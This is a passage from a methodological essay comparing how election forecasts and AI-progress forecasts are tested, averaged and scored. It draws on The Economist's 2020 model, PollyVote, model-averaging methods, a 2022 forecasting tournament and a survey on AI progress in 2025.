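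Failing a held-out test is stronger evidence against a method than passing one is in its favor, because the method failed even though the modeler had every advantage.

### The Economist's forecast in 2020

The Economist's 2020 forecast is unusually well documented because its makers published their code and discussed its faults during the campaign. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020) explain in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election* that it combined state and national polls with a fundamentals model fitted using the elastic net. They checked the whole model on the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections and on the first months of 2020.

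These checks used some hindsight. For the 2008 test, the code in Gelman and Heidemanns (2020), *State and national presidential election forecasting model*, removes every poll that ended after the forecast date. But when it adds up the states, it weights them by their actual 2008 turnout, which nobody knew before the election. The effect is probably tiny, since a state's share of the national vote changes little in four years.

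The team tested the new model on the 2016 election, whose problems had helped to shape it. Polls in key midwestern states had misled forecasters that year because they didn't adjust properly for who was answering. The new model included corrections for differences between polls, such as whether they adjusted for the respondents' party. Even with these corrections, it overrated Hillary Clinton in those states. For 2008 and 2012, the team had to run a simpler version because the old polling data lacked some of the details the corrections needed.

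In October 2020, a reader's criticism prompted Morris to check the model's 95 percent intervals against all 150 state results from the three past elections. About 5 percent of results should fall outside such intervals, but *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast* reports that nearly 10 percent did, a few by a wide margin. The team hadn't noticed because they had focused on the national result and the swing states, while many of the bad misses were in states like Hawaii and Wyoming. The reader also found a mistake in the testing code, which had stored 90 percent intervals instead of 95 percent ones. Morris corrected it and thought the published graphs were unaffected.

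The team decided not to change the model before the election because they expected almost no effect on the national forecast. But later that month, when the model gave Joe Biden a 95 percent chance of winning the Electoral College, *Concerns with our Economist election forecast* discussed whether such probabilities were too close to 100 percent. The model assumed that errors follow a bell curve, on which large errors are very rare. Months earlier, the team had tried a curve with fatter tails, which makes large errors more common. It made little difference to the 2020 forecast or to the tests on past elections, so they kept the simpler curve.

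Biden's chance at that time was around 85 percent, a level at which the choice of curve matters little, but it matters much more near certainty. If a candidate leads by three standard deviations, the bell curve gives a 99.9 percent chance of winning, while the fatter-tailed curve gives 98 percent, which makes defeat about 15 times as likely. The effect on the full model would have been smaller, because many other parts of it also add uncertainty.

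The probabilities that an election forecast gives to extreme results (its tails) have to rest on assumptions, because there are too few past elections to test them. As Gelman and colleagues point out, a 1-in-20 event should happen only once in 80 years of presidential elections, so even ten past elections are far too few to check a 95 percent interval.

By election eve, Biden's chance of winning had risen to 97 percent. He won with about 52 percent of the two-party vote, compared with a forecast of about 54 percent. *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting* (Gelman, 2021) gives the forecast's 95 percent interval as 51.5 to 57.3 percent, so the result fell near the bottom. In Michigan and Wisconsin, Biden was forecast to win 54 percent and won 51 percent.

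Gelman and Morris (2020), in *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election*, put the average miss across states at about 2.5 points of a candidate's vote share. Fortune (2020) calculated an average miss of 4.5 points in battleground states, but it measured the margin between the candidates. An error of 2.25 points in one candidate's share moves the margin by 4.5, so the two figures are similar.

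Gelman and Morris wrote that the polls had "messed up" and that their forecast had partly failed by not correcting for it. They had widened the forecast's intervals to allow for an error shared across polls, but had not shifted the forecast toward Donald Trump. Gelman thought the most likely causes were that Trump's supporters were less willing to answer polls, even after the usual adjustments, and that more of them turned out to vote. The model allowed for polling errors of roughly 3 points in either direction, but an error of 2 points was still at the high end of what the team expected.

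Gelman and Morris found that a simple baseline, Clinton's 2016 share plus 2 points in every state, would have predicted the 2020 election about as well as their poll-based forecast. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody knew beforehand to add 2 points. But even with nothing added, Clinton's national share of 51 percent was closer to Biden's 52 percent than the forecast was.

### Testing AI trend forecasts on past models

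Researchers test forecasts of AI trends in much the same way, with AI models in place of elections. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods of predicting the best score on a benchmark. Each method starts from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two methods predict the score directly from that input. The other four first predict one of two general measures of ability and then convert it into a score. The first measure is the model's Elo rating, which is based on people's choices between pairs of anonymous answers. The second, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures how models differ overall.

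They used 38 models and six benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge and reasoning. They sorted the models by release date into four equal groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second. Then they fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. In this rolling test, they scored only models that were the best so far. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

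| Route to the benchmark score | From computing power | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

They took some care to keep later information out of the test, calculating PC-1 from only the data available at each point and leaving out the benchmark they were predicting.

The ranking is still uncertain. Few models are the best of their time, so the errors are noisy, and the 1.3-point difference between the two leading methods means little. The second-best and worst methods both use the Elo rating, so it is hard to draw a general lesson about its value.

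For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the route from release date through Elo, because Elo ratings were available for nearly all the leading models. They predicted that by January 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, or 54 percent if the agents had only simple tools. The test gives these forecasts limited support because some of its windows covered only two months, while the forecasts extended about a year ahead, and because it included no agent benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that nearly all their data came from before "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

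*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether the written record of how a model solved easy problems can predict its ability on harder ones. A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so that scores no longer separate them. The methods estimate ability rather than forecast trends, but the researchers tested them in a similar way, calibrating each method on the models of one half-year and predicting the ability of the next half-year's models.

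The best method used an AI judge to compare pairs of these records. In the main test, on models from late 2025 and early 2026, its squared error was about a fifth that of a naive forecast, which gave every new model the average ability of the previous group. The method proved much less dependable than this result suggested when the researchers extended the test back to early 2024 for mathematics and science. Over five half-years in each subject, the judge failed to beat the naive forecast in four of the ten cases. It underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, and methods based on simple features such as length did far worse.

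### Leaks peculiar to AI

AI forecasters can choose among many more measures than election forecasters can, and they usually choose after seeing how each one behaved. Researchers tend to drop benchmarks that models solved within months or scored near zero on for years, because these make poor trend lines. This selection is part of why the remaining benchmarks have smooth histories. If a forecaster shows that a straight line would have predicted the last three years of scores on one of them, the good fit reflects how the benchmark was selected as much as how well the method works.

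METR's time horizons have a version of this problem. The trend goes back to 2019, but METR introduced the measure in 2025. A test that predicts 2023 from earlier horizons therefore uses estimates that did not exist in 2022. METR later changed its tasks, which also altered its estimates for old models, so each estimate needs a publication date as much as economic statistics do.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, which accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. One mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, accounted for 97 percent on its own. But it had only about ten models in common with METR's data, and they warned that high correlations are much easier to get with so few. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough data to check, the median was 62 percent. Anyone who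 reported only FrontierMath would have overstated how well benchmarks generally predict time horizons.

Their check of the combined scale also used a random split, with about 60 percent of the models for fitting and the rest for testing. As in leave-one-out testing, the fit can include models released after the ones it has to predict. That is reasonable when the aim is to convert one measure into another, as it was here, but it doesn't show how well the conversion works for future models. The combined scale can also leak later information into earlier scores, because adding a benchmark or model can change the estimated ability of old models. A fair rolling test therefore has to rebuild the whole scale at each date from the data available then.

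Models can also score higher after their release, because people build better tools around them. With the simple tools that Pimpale and colleagues used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified. The best public system built on the same model solved 62 percent. If a tester records the higher score at the model's release date, the data for that date will include progress made later.

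An AI forecaster may already have seen the outcomes it is tested on. Some tests ask AI systems about past events and supply only documents published before each event. This works for a while, but as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out, the outcomes eventually enter the training data of newer models. An AI system could then seem to forecast the events of 2025 very well because it remembers what happened.

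Even a test without leaks may measure the wrong thing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the relation between benchmark scores and general intelligence is unclear. Predicting benchmark scores well therefore doesn't show that a method can predict general intelligence. A forecast of when AI will take over AI research needs further assumptions that past scores can't test.

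### A protocol for an honest test

Four rules would remove many of these problems, for elections and AI alike:

1. **Freeze the code before scoring it.** This includes the predictors, the starting year and the treatment of odd cases. Publish the code as well, since an outside reader found the mistake in The Economist's tests. If a later result suggests a better version, run both for several rounds, as Campbell recommends, and let new outcomes decide.
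2. **Date the data.** Use economic figures, benchmark scores and ratings as they stood on the day of each imaginary forecast. For an AI forecaster, record when its training data ends and ask only about later events.
3. **Count the variants.** Report how many equations, benchmarks and starting dates were tried, and give the scores of all of them. These choices can matter a great deal. In 2000, Abramowitz and Holbrook both used presidential approval, the economy and the party's time in office, but measured the first two differently, and their forecasts for Gore were 7 points apart.
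4. **Include a naive baseline, and fix it in advance.** From 1948 to 2004, according to Campbell, simply guessing a tie or the average past vote missed by 4.5 points. Polls taken around Labor Day missed by 4.0, and the final polls by 2.3. An election model that can't beat the polls available on the same day adds little. For AI, one baseline is that the best score stays where it is, and a harder one is that it keeps rising at last year's rate.

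## Does averaging help when there is too little data to choose weights?

Tests on past data can expose a bad method, but they rarely show which of several reasonable methods is best. Forecasters can avoid that choice by averaging. An average of several forecasts usually does better than one picked from among them, and when there are few outcomes to learn from, equal weights usually do better than estimated ones. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between forecasts, and both election models and AI timeline models share a lot of their error.

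### How errors cancel

In 2012, Barack Obama won 52.0 percent of the two-party vote. Abramowitz's model had predicted 50.6 percent and a model by Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien had predicted 52.6, an average error of 1.0 points. The average of the two forecasts was 51.6 percent, which missed by 0.4 points. The two models' errors partly cancelled because their forecasts were on either side of the result, which Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues (2013) call "bracketing" in *Combining Forecasts*.

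Another model, by Carl Klarner, predicted 51.2 percent. Averaging it with Abramowitz's forecast gives 50.9, a miss of 1.1 points. That equals the average of their separate misses, because both forecasts were too low and their errors didn't cancel. An average can never miss by more than its components do on average, though it can miss by more than the best one. When two forecasts fall on either side of the result, their average beats even the better one as long as the larger miss is less than three times the smaller.

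All seven forecasts of the 2000 election overestimated Al Gore's share of the vote. Their average, 56.0 percent, was 5.7 points too high, which was the same as the average error of the individual forecasts.

How much averaging should help depends on the correlation between the errors. Suppose K forecasts are equally good, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ. The error variance of their average is

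σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

This is the formula behind the effective sample size of state results, with forecasts in place of states. Adding forecasts shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. For five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8, the bracket is 0.8 + 0.2/5, or 0.84. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by only 8 percent, to 0.92 of its former size. The table shows the reduction in other cases.

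| Correlation of errors | 2 forecasts | 5 forecasts | 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 55% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 23% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 8% | 10% |

Two forecasts with unrelated errors are worth more than twenty with a correlation of 0.5.

Studies of real forecasts fit this pattern. Graefe and colleagues cite a review of thirty studies in which averaging cut the error by 12 percent. They also describe a comparison of 22 economic forecasters in which averaging pairs of forecasts cut the error by 2 percent when the methods were most similar and by 21 percent when they were most different. *Do econometric models provide more accurate forecasts when they are more conservative?* (Graefe, Green and Armstrong, 2015) reports that averaging eight US election models, and separately two Australian ones, cut the error by 25 percent. By the formula, averaging eight forecasts would cut the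 error by that much if their errors had a correlation of about 0.5.

### Bayesian model averaging and the 2000 election

A modeler who can't decide between 36 reasonable equations can also average those. Bartels (1997), in *Specification Uncertainty and Model Averaging*, introduced political scientists to a way of doing this called Bayesian model averaging. Each equation gets a weight equal to the probability that it is the right one, given the data and assuming that one of the equations on the list is right. If the modeler starts with no favorite, the weight is approximately proportional to

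(1 − R²)^(−N/2) × N^(−k/2)

R² is the share of the variation in the vote that the equation accounts for, N is the number of elections, and k is the number of predictors. The first part rewards a close fit, and the second penalizes extra predictors.

Suppose two equations, each with two predictors, are fitted to 13 elections, and one explains 80 percent of the variation and the other 85 percent. The second equation's weight is (0.20/0.15)^6.5, or about 6.5, times the first's, so it gets 87 percent of the total. That is a lot of confidence to base on a small difference in fit, which one unusual election could reverse.

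The method's treatment of uncertainty is more useful. In Bartels's formula, the variance of the combined forecast is the weighted average of the separate variances plus a term for how much the forecasts differ. The margin of error therefore grows when reasonable equations disagree. A modeler who publishes only a favorite equation hides that disagreement.

Soon after the 2000 election, Larry Bartels and John Zaller took a weighted average of 48 models and found that it missed the result by half a point, as Plain Blog About Politics' *Q1* (2010) recounts. The choice of economic measure explains much of this. Output kept growing through 2000, but growth in real disposable income (household income after taxes, adjusted for inflation) had stalled. Bartels and Zaller concluded that the fundamentals had favored Gore only modestly.

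Fiorina and colleagues objected that the average was accurate only because Bartels and Zaller had included models that predicted Gore would lose by 2 to 4 points, which offset the models that predicted he would win comfortably. They suggested that the article must be a "brilliantly executed spoof" of election forecasting.

The objection is partly right, because averaging is supposed to work by offsetting errors, and income was a respectable measure of the economy before 2000. But Bartels and Zaller chose their 48 models after they knew the result, and nobody published that average before the election. Choosing which models to average gives a modeler the same hidden freedom as choosing predictors.

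### Ensemble Bayesian model averaging

Bartels's method needs to know how each equation fits the data, so it can't include a betting market or an expert's guess. Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward, in *Improving Predictions Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging* (2012), adapted a method from weather forecasting that needs only each source's past predictions. It treats the coming result as a draw from one of several bell curves, one centered on each forecast and all equally wide, and the weights are the chances of drawing from each curve. A computer estimates them in three steps:

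1. Start with equal weights.
2. For each past election, divide the credit among the models. A model's share is proportional to its weight times the height of its curve at the actual result. If the curves have a standard deviation of 2 points, a model that missed by 1 point gets 73 percent of the credit and one that missed by 3 points gets 27 percent.
3. Make each model's new weight its average share over all the elections, re-estimate the width of the curves, and repeat until the weights stop changing.

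The method gives more weight to models that were accurate and to models whose accurate predictions differed from the others'. If two models are nearly identical, it splits the weight between them.

Montgomery and colleagues applied it to six presidential models. For each election from 1976 to 2008, they estimated the models from earlier elections, set the weights from performance since 1952 and made a forecast. The ensemble missed by 1.5 points on average, compared with 1.8 for the best single model and 3.2 for the worst. Its 67 percent intervals contained six of the nine results and its 90 percent intervals contained eight. That is about as many as expected, but nine elections are too few to show much about calibration.

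The table shows the weights and errors for the last two elections. A plus sign means the forecast was too high for the president's party. The bottom row, which Montgomery and colleagues did not report, is the plain average of the six errors.

| Model | Weight, 2004 | Error, 2004 | Weight, 2008 | Error, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell | 0.40 | +0.5 | 0.36 | +6.3 |
| Abramowitz | 0.00 | +2.2 | 0.06 | −2.4 |
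| Hibbs | 0.12 | +1.5 | 0.25 | −1.4 |
| Fair | 0.48 | +4.8 | 0.00 | −2.0 |
| Lewis-Beck and Tien | 0.00 | −0.4 | 0.17 | −2.6 |
| Erikson and Wlezien | 0.00 | +4.8 | 0.17 | −0.1 |
| Ensemble | | +2.1 | | −0.5 |
| Equal weights | | +2.2 | | −0.4 |

(The ensemble's errors aren't exactly the weighted averages of the errors above them, presumably because its point forecast is the middle of the combined distribution rather than the mean.)

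In both 2004 and 2008, the model with the largest weight had the largest error. Fair's model had almost half the weight in 2004, but a single bad forecast reduced its weight to nothing by 2008. Abramowitz's model had fitted past elections more closely than any other, but it got no weight in 2004 because its predictions were so similar to those of two other models. Over the two elections, the ensemble and the plain average both had an average error of 1.3 points, so estimating the weights did not improve accuracy.

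The test also used some hindsight, because Montgomery and colleagues applied the equations that the modelers were using in 2008 to every earlier election. They also set the weights partly from elections used to estimate the models, which favors models that overfit.

In 2012 they made a real forecast. According to Freethought Blogs' *Averaging the fundamentals models* (2012), the ensemble gave Obama 50.3 percent, while the average of many fundamentals models collected by the political scientist Larry Sabato gave him 50.2 percent. Both forecasts were almost 2 points too low.

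### Why estimated weights lose

Montgomery and colleagues compared their ensemble with its components, but for presidential elections they did not compare it with a simple average. Graefe, Küchenhoff and colleagues (2015) reanalyzed and extended the presidential example in *Limitations of Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging for forecasting social science problems*. They found that the ensemble's error was 33 percent higher than the simple average's. In the five studies of economic forecasts they also reviewed, the simple average was more accurate in four, and the ensemble's error was 5 percent higher overall.

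Part of the reason is that the best model keeps changing. The same research found a negative correlation between a model's accuracy in one election and its accuracy in the next, so weights based on past accuracy favored models that tended to be less accurate the next time.

Estimated weights would do worse than equal weights even without that reversal, because a dozen elections are too few to estimate them well. Suppose six forecasts are equally good and equally correlated, so equal weights are best, but a forecaster who doesn't know this estimates the weights by least squares from n past elections. If the errors are normally distributed, the average squared error on a new election is higher than with equal weights by a fraction of 5/(n − 6). With 13 elections that is 5/7, which makes the typical miss 31 percent larger. With 100 elections, it would be less than 3 percent larger. The ensemble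 method doesn't allow negative weights, which should reduce the extra error, so it is partly a coincidence that 31 percent is close to the 33 percent that Graefe and colleagues found.

Economists have so often seen equal weights do well when combining forecasts that they call it the "forecast combination puzzle". Equal weights work here for the same reason they work for the predictors inside a model, and they are rarely very far from the best weights.

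Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward, who invented the presidential ensemble, accepted part of this criticism in *Calibrating ensemble forecasting models with sparse data in the social sciences* (2015). They conceded that the standard method can misjudge the weights when there are many models and few outcomes. They added a "wisdom of the crowds" setting, c, which guarantees each of K models a weight of at least c/K. With six models and a c of 0.3, every model gets at least 5 percent of the weight. Setting c to 0 gives the original method, and setting it to 1 gives equal weights. The adjustment improved the ensemble's forecasts of the 2012 election and of US unemployment. But someone still has to choose c, and twenty elections provide little evidence about the right value.

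### PollyVote's record

The longest test of equal weights in election forecasting is PollyVote, which a group of forecasting researchers started in 2004. It averages the forecasts within each type of method, then averages the results across types, so that a dozen similar regression models don't outweigh the single betting market that forecasts the national vote.

Over the five elections from 2004 to 2020, PollyVote's forecasts in the last 100 days missed the two-party vote by 0.8 points on average, less than any of its components. The researchers added new types of method during those years, so the low error may partly reflect hindsight, but they kept to equal weights throughout.

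PollyVote did much worse in 2016, when it overestimated Hillary Clinton's share by 1.9 points. The next table gives figures from *Assessing the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election Popular Vote Forecasts* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017). Index models rate the candidates on qualities such as leadership, and citizen forecasts come from surveys that ask people who they think will win. The past figures for experts and index models cover fewer elections.

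| Method | Average miss, 1992–2012 | Average error, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | 2.8 | +1.5 |
| Regression models | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Experts | 1.5 | +2.1 |
| Index models | 1.4 | +2.6 |
| Betting market | 1.3 | +4.8 |
| Citizen forecasts | 1.2 | +1.1 |

Five of the six methods overestimated Clinton, so averaging them cancelled little of the error. The six missed by 2.3 points on average and PollyVote missed by 1.9. All of that gain came from the regression models, the only method that underestimated her. Weights based on past accuracy would have increased the error, because they would have favored the betting market, which had one of the best records. Weighting each method by the inverse square of its past miss would have produced a combined error of about 2.3 points, compared with 1.8 for equal weights on the same figures.

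The methods were less diverse than they looked. In the last 100 days, 75 of 77 individual expert forecasts were too high for Clinton. In *Predicting elections*, Graefe (2018) examined 452 expert forecasts from four elections and concluded that experts tend to follow the polls and make too little use of the fundamentals. Bettors read the same polls, so a polling error can enter the average through several methods.

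Something similar seems to have happened in 2024. In early October, PollyVote predicted that Kamala Harris would get 50.8 percent of the two-party vote and gave her a 65 percent chance of winning the popular vote. She got 49.2 percent, so the forecast was off by 1.6 points, twice the error of predicting a tie. The polls had her ahead by about 3 points, and forecasts that used them were generally more favorable to her than those that didn't.

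### Two ways to average a date

Averaging seems to help on short-range AI questions, as it does elsewhere. In a 2022 tournament, the median forecast did better than the typical participant. Timeline forecasts are harder to average because each one is a probability distribution, and there is more than one way to average distributions.

Suppose that at the end of 2026, Ana's median date for some milestone is the end of 2030 and Ben's is the end of 2045. Both think the wait could easily be almost three times as long or as short as their medians imply, which gives Ana an 80 percent range from mid 2028 to early 2038 and Ben one from 2033 to 2079. (The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8.)

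One method averages Ana's and Ben's probabilities for each date. The other averages their dates at each percentile, such as the median or the 10th percentile.

| Milestone reached by the end of | Ana | Ben | Averaging probabilities | Averaging dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | under 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2030 | 50% | 3% | 26% | 9% |
| 2035 | 84% | 18% | 51% | 38% |
| 2045 | 97% | 50% | 74% | 73% |
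| 2060 | over 99% | 77% | 88% | 91% |

Averaging the dates in the two forecasts gives a median of mid 2038, while averaging their probabilities gives a median of September 2035. The results differ more in the early years. For 2030, averaging the probabilities gives a 26 percent chance and averaging the dates gives 9 percent, a difference that would matter to someone deciding how urgently to prepare.

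The right method depends on why Ana and Ben disagree. If they use the same model but separately made rough estimates of one input, such as the present doubling time, one estimate may well be too high and the other too low, so it makes sense to average the estimates or the dates. But if Ana thinks AI will greatly speed up AI research and Ben thinks a shortage of chips or data will prevent that, one of them is probably closer to right, and the compromise date of 2038 follows from neither view. Averaging the probabilities gives weight to both possibilities, as Bartels's formula does when it adds the disagreement between models to the uncertainty.

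Most disputes about AI timelines are of the second kind, so averaging probabilities is usually the safer choice. It also works when a forecaster thinks the milestone may never happen, which leaves some percentiles without a date to average. As with vote forecasts, the Brier score of an averaged probability is never worse than the average of the separate scores. If the milestone arrives by the end of 2030, Ana scores 0.25 on that question and Ben scores 0.95, an average of 0.60, while the averaged forecast scores 0.54.

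Averaging probabilities can be too cautious when forecasters hold separate evidence. If two people start from even odds and each reaches 70 percent from an independent clue, someone who knew both clues should say about 84 percent, but the average is still 70 percent. This matters less when forecasters have all seen the same evidence, as most AI forecasters have.

### How many independent AI forecasts are there?

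Many prominent AI forecasts draw on METR's time horizons, including Cotra's, the April 2025 model and the first version of the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Project's newer method starts from programmer speedups instead, but its November revision also used evidence from METR. If METR's tasks are easier to automate than real work, several forecasts will be too early for the same reason.

Switching to other benchmarks may not help much, because the combined scale that Ho and colleagues built closely tracks METR's horizons. Surveys and tournaments look more independent, but many of the participants have seen METR's graph, much as election experts have seen the polls.

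The people behind the methods overlap too, as with the three that Lifland and colleagues compared in August. Graefe and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which averaging one estimate from each of two people was generally more accurate than averaging four estimates from one person. If the same holds for forecasting methods, adding one forecast from an outsider who used different data may improve the average more than adding a fourth method from the same group.

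The milestones in timeline forecasts haven't happened yet, so nobody can measure the correlation between the forecasts' errors or weight the forecasts by their past performance on these milestones. If the correlation is 0.8 and each of five forecasts typically misses by five years, their average will typically miss by about 4.6 years.

### When equal weights are wrong

Equal weights are most likely to mislead when several forecasts are near-duplicates. Suppose five models built on time horizons each give a 50 percent chance of a milestone by 2030, and one forecast built on other evidence gives 10 percent. A plain average of the six is 43 percent. PollyVote's procedure would average the five first, then average that result with the sixth, giving 30 percent. Neither number is clearly right. PollyVote's procedure may give the five too little weight, since they aren't exact copies and the sixth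 may be poor. But the plain average would rise if somebody published another version of the same model, which isn't a good reason to expect the milestone sooner.

Equal weights also make a plainly faulty forecast count as much as a sound one. Montgomery and colleagues tested their ensemble on insurgencies in 29 countries, estimating the weights from 696 cases (two years of monthly records). One of the three models was deliberately crude, and its estimated weight was zero. On the following year's cases, the ensemble's Brier score was 0.04, compared with 0.052 for a simple average. The cases weren't independent, but they far outnumbered presidential elections, and one model was obviously worse than the others.

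Estimating weights can help even with modest data when there are only two forecasts and one is much better. If they typically miss by 2 and 3 points and their errors are unrelated, the best weights are 69 and 31 percent. These make the typical miss 8 percent smaller than equal weights would, and about eight past elections are enough for estimated weights to beat equal ones. With six forecasts of similar quality, the possible gain is smaller and there are more weights to get wrong.

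When no milestones have resolved, AI forecasters can only exclude or discount a forecast for reasons other than its track record, but some of those reasons are good. Once the coding error in the April 2025 model was found, it made sense to correct the model rather than average its faulty date with others. A forecast made before a large change in the trend also deserves less weight than one that accounts for the change. Campbell's 2008 forecast could have been given less weight in advance for a similar reason, because it used polls from early September and the Republican convention was unusually late that year.

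A surprising result is a poor reason to leave a forecast out. Fair's model predicted 44.0 percent for Clinton in 2016 and missed by 7.1 points, more than any other regression model PollyVote used. Anyone who dropped the model because of that result would have lost a forecast that was almost exact in 2024. Graefe and colleagues recommend choosing the method of combination before seeing the forecasts, so that nobody can adjust it to get the result they want. They also cite evidence that using a fixed rule to drop the most extreme forecasts, or move them closer to the rest, is slightly more accurate than a plain average, particularly when the forecasts vary widely.

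## How have AI forecasts done on the questions that have resolved?

Well over a hundred questions about AI have resolved since 2018, giving AI forecasters a true out-of-sample record. Since 2022, the forecasts have been too low more often than too high. The record is much less useful for ranking forecasters, because many of the questions depended on the same few events.

### The 2022 tournament

The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters, who had excellent records on earlier questions, or experts in fields such as AI and climate. They answered 172 questions, ranging from benchmark scores a few years ahead to catastrophic risks by 2100, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

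In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Institute lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI outcomes that later happened. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

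| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' probabilities. But they are not independent, because a strong new language model raises scores on all three benchmarks at once and probably does better at the olympiad too. If the four outcomes together provide only as much evidence as one, the odds are about 3 to 1.

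On the climate questions, by contrast, both groups forecast too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

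Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and was not statistically significant. A separate sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

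Short-run accuracy did not show whose estimates of long-run risk to believe, which the organizers had also hoped to learn. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was significant.

That result rules out a strong link only if the accuracy scores measure skill reasonably well. If luck played no part in the scores, a study of 169 people would rarely miss a true correlation of 0.3. If luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in scores, the same correlation would appear as 0.15, which a study of this size could easily miss. Skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may also have little to do with skill at predicting human extinction.

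More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. A "yes" would favor the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, so we will probably learn very little from the answer.

### The survey for 2025

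Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress through December 2025. It recruited the 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that analyzed the answers, describes the respondents as mostly junior. 73 percent said they had some experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

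The table gives the survey's five benchmarks. The starting scores include OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
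| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts missed by 10 points on average, while predicting no change would have missed by 30.

Some of these results are less certain than they look. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3 percent, but a later correction to 72.6 percent doubled the forecast's error. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Untested newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

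Respondents' written reasons help explain the worst miss, on Cybench. Many thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because they would attract scrutiny, and others described the tasks as hard without extending the trend in scores. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected scores to rise quickly to about 90 percent because companies were competing on it. Epoch AI finds those arguments sound and is unsure why scores stopped near 81 percent.

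The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65 percent for model autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three rose. These probabilities have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time, but three questions are too few to show much about accuracy. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI removed the category.

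Revenue was the most striking miss. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey was partly at fault because it gave the current figure as $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the year-end figure at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the outdated figure, and the same growth from Epoch AI's figure would have given about $22 billion. Measured as a ratio, roughly half the miss came from old data and the rest from unexpectedly fast growth.

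But respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2 percent, and the actual figure was about 0.6 percent.

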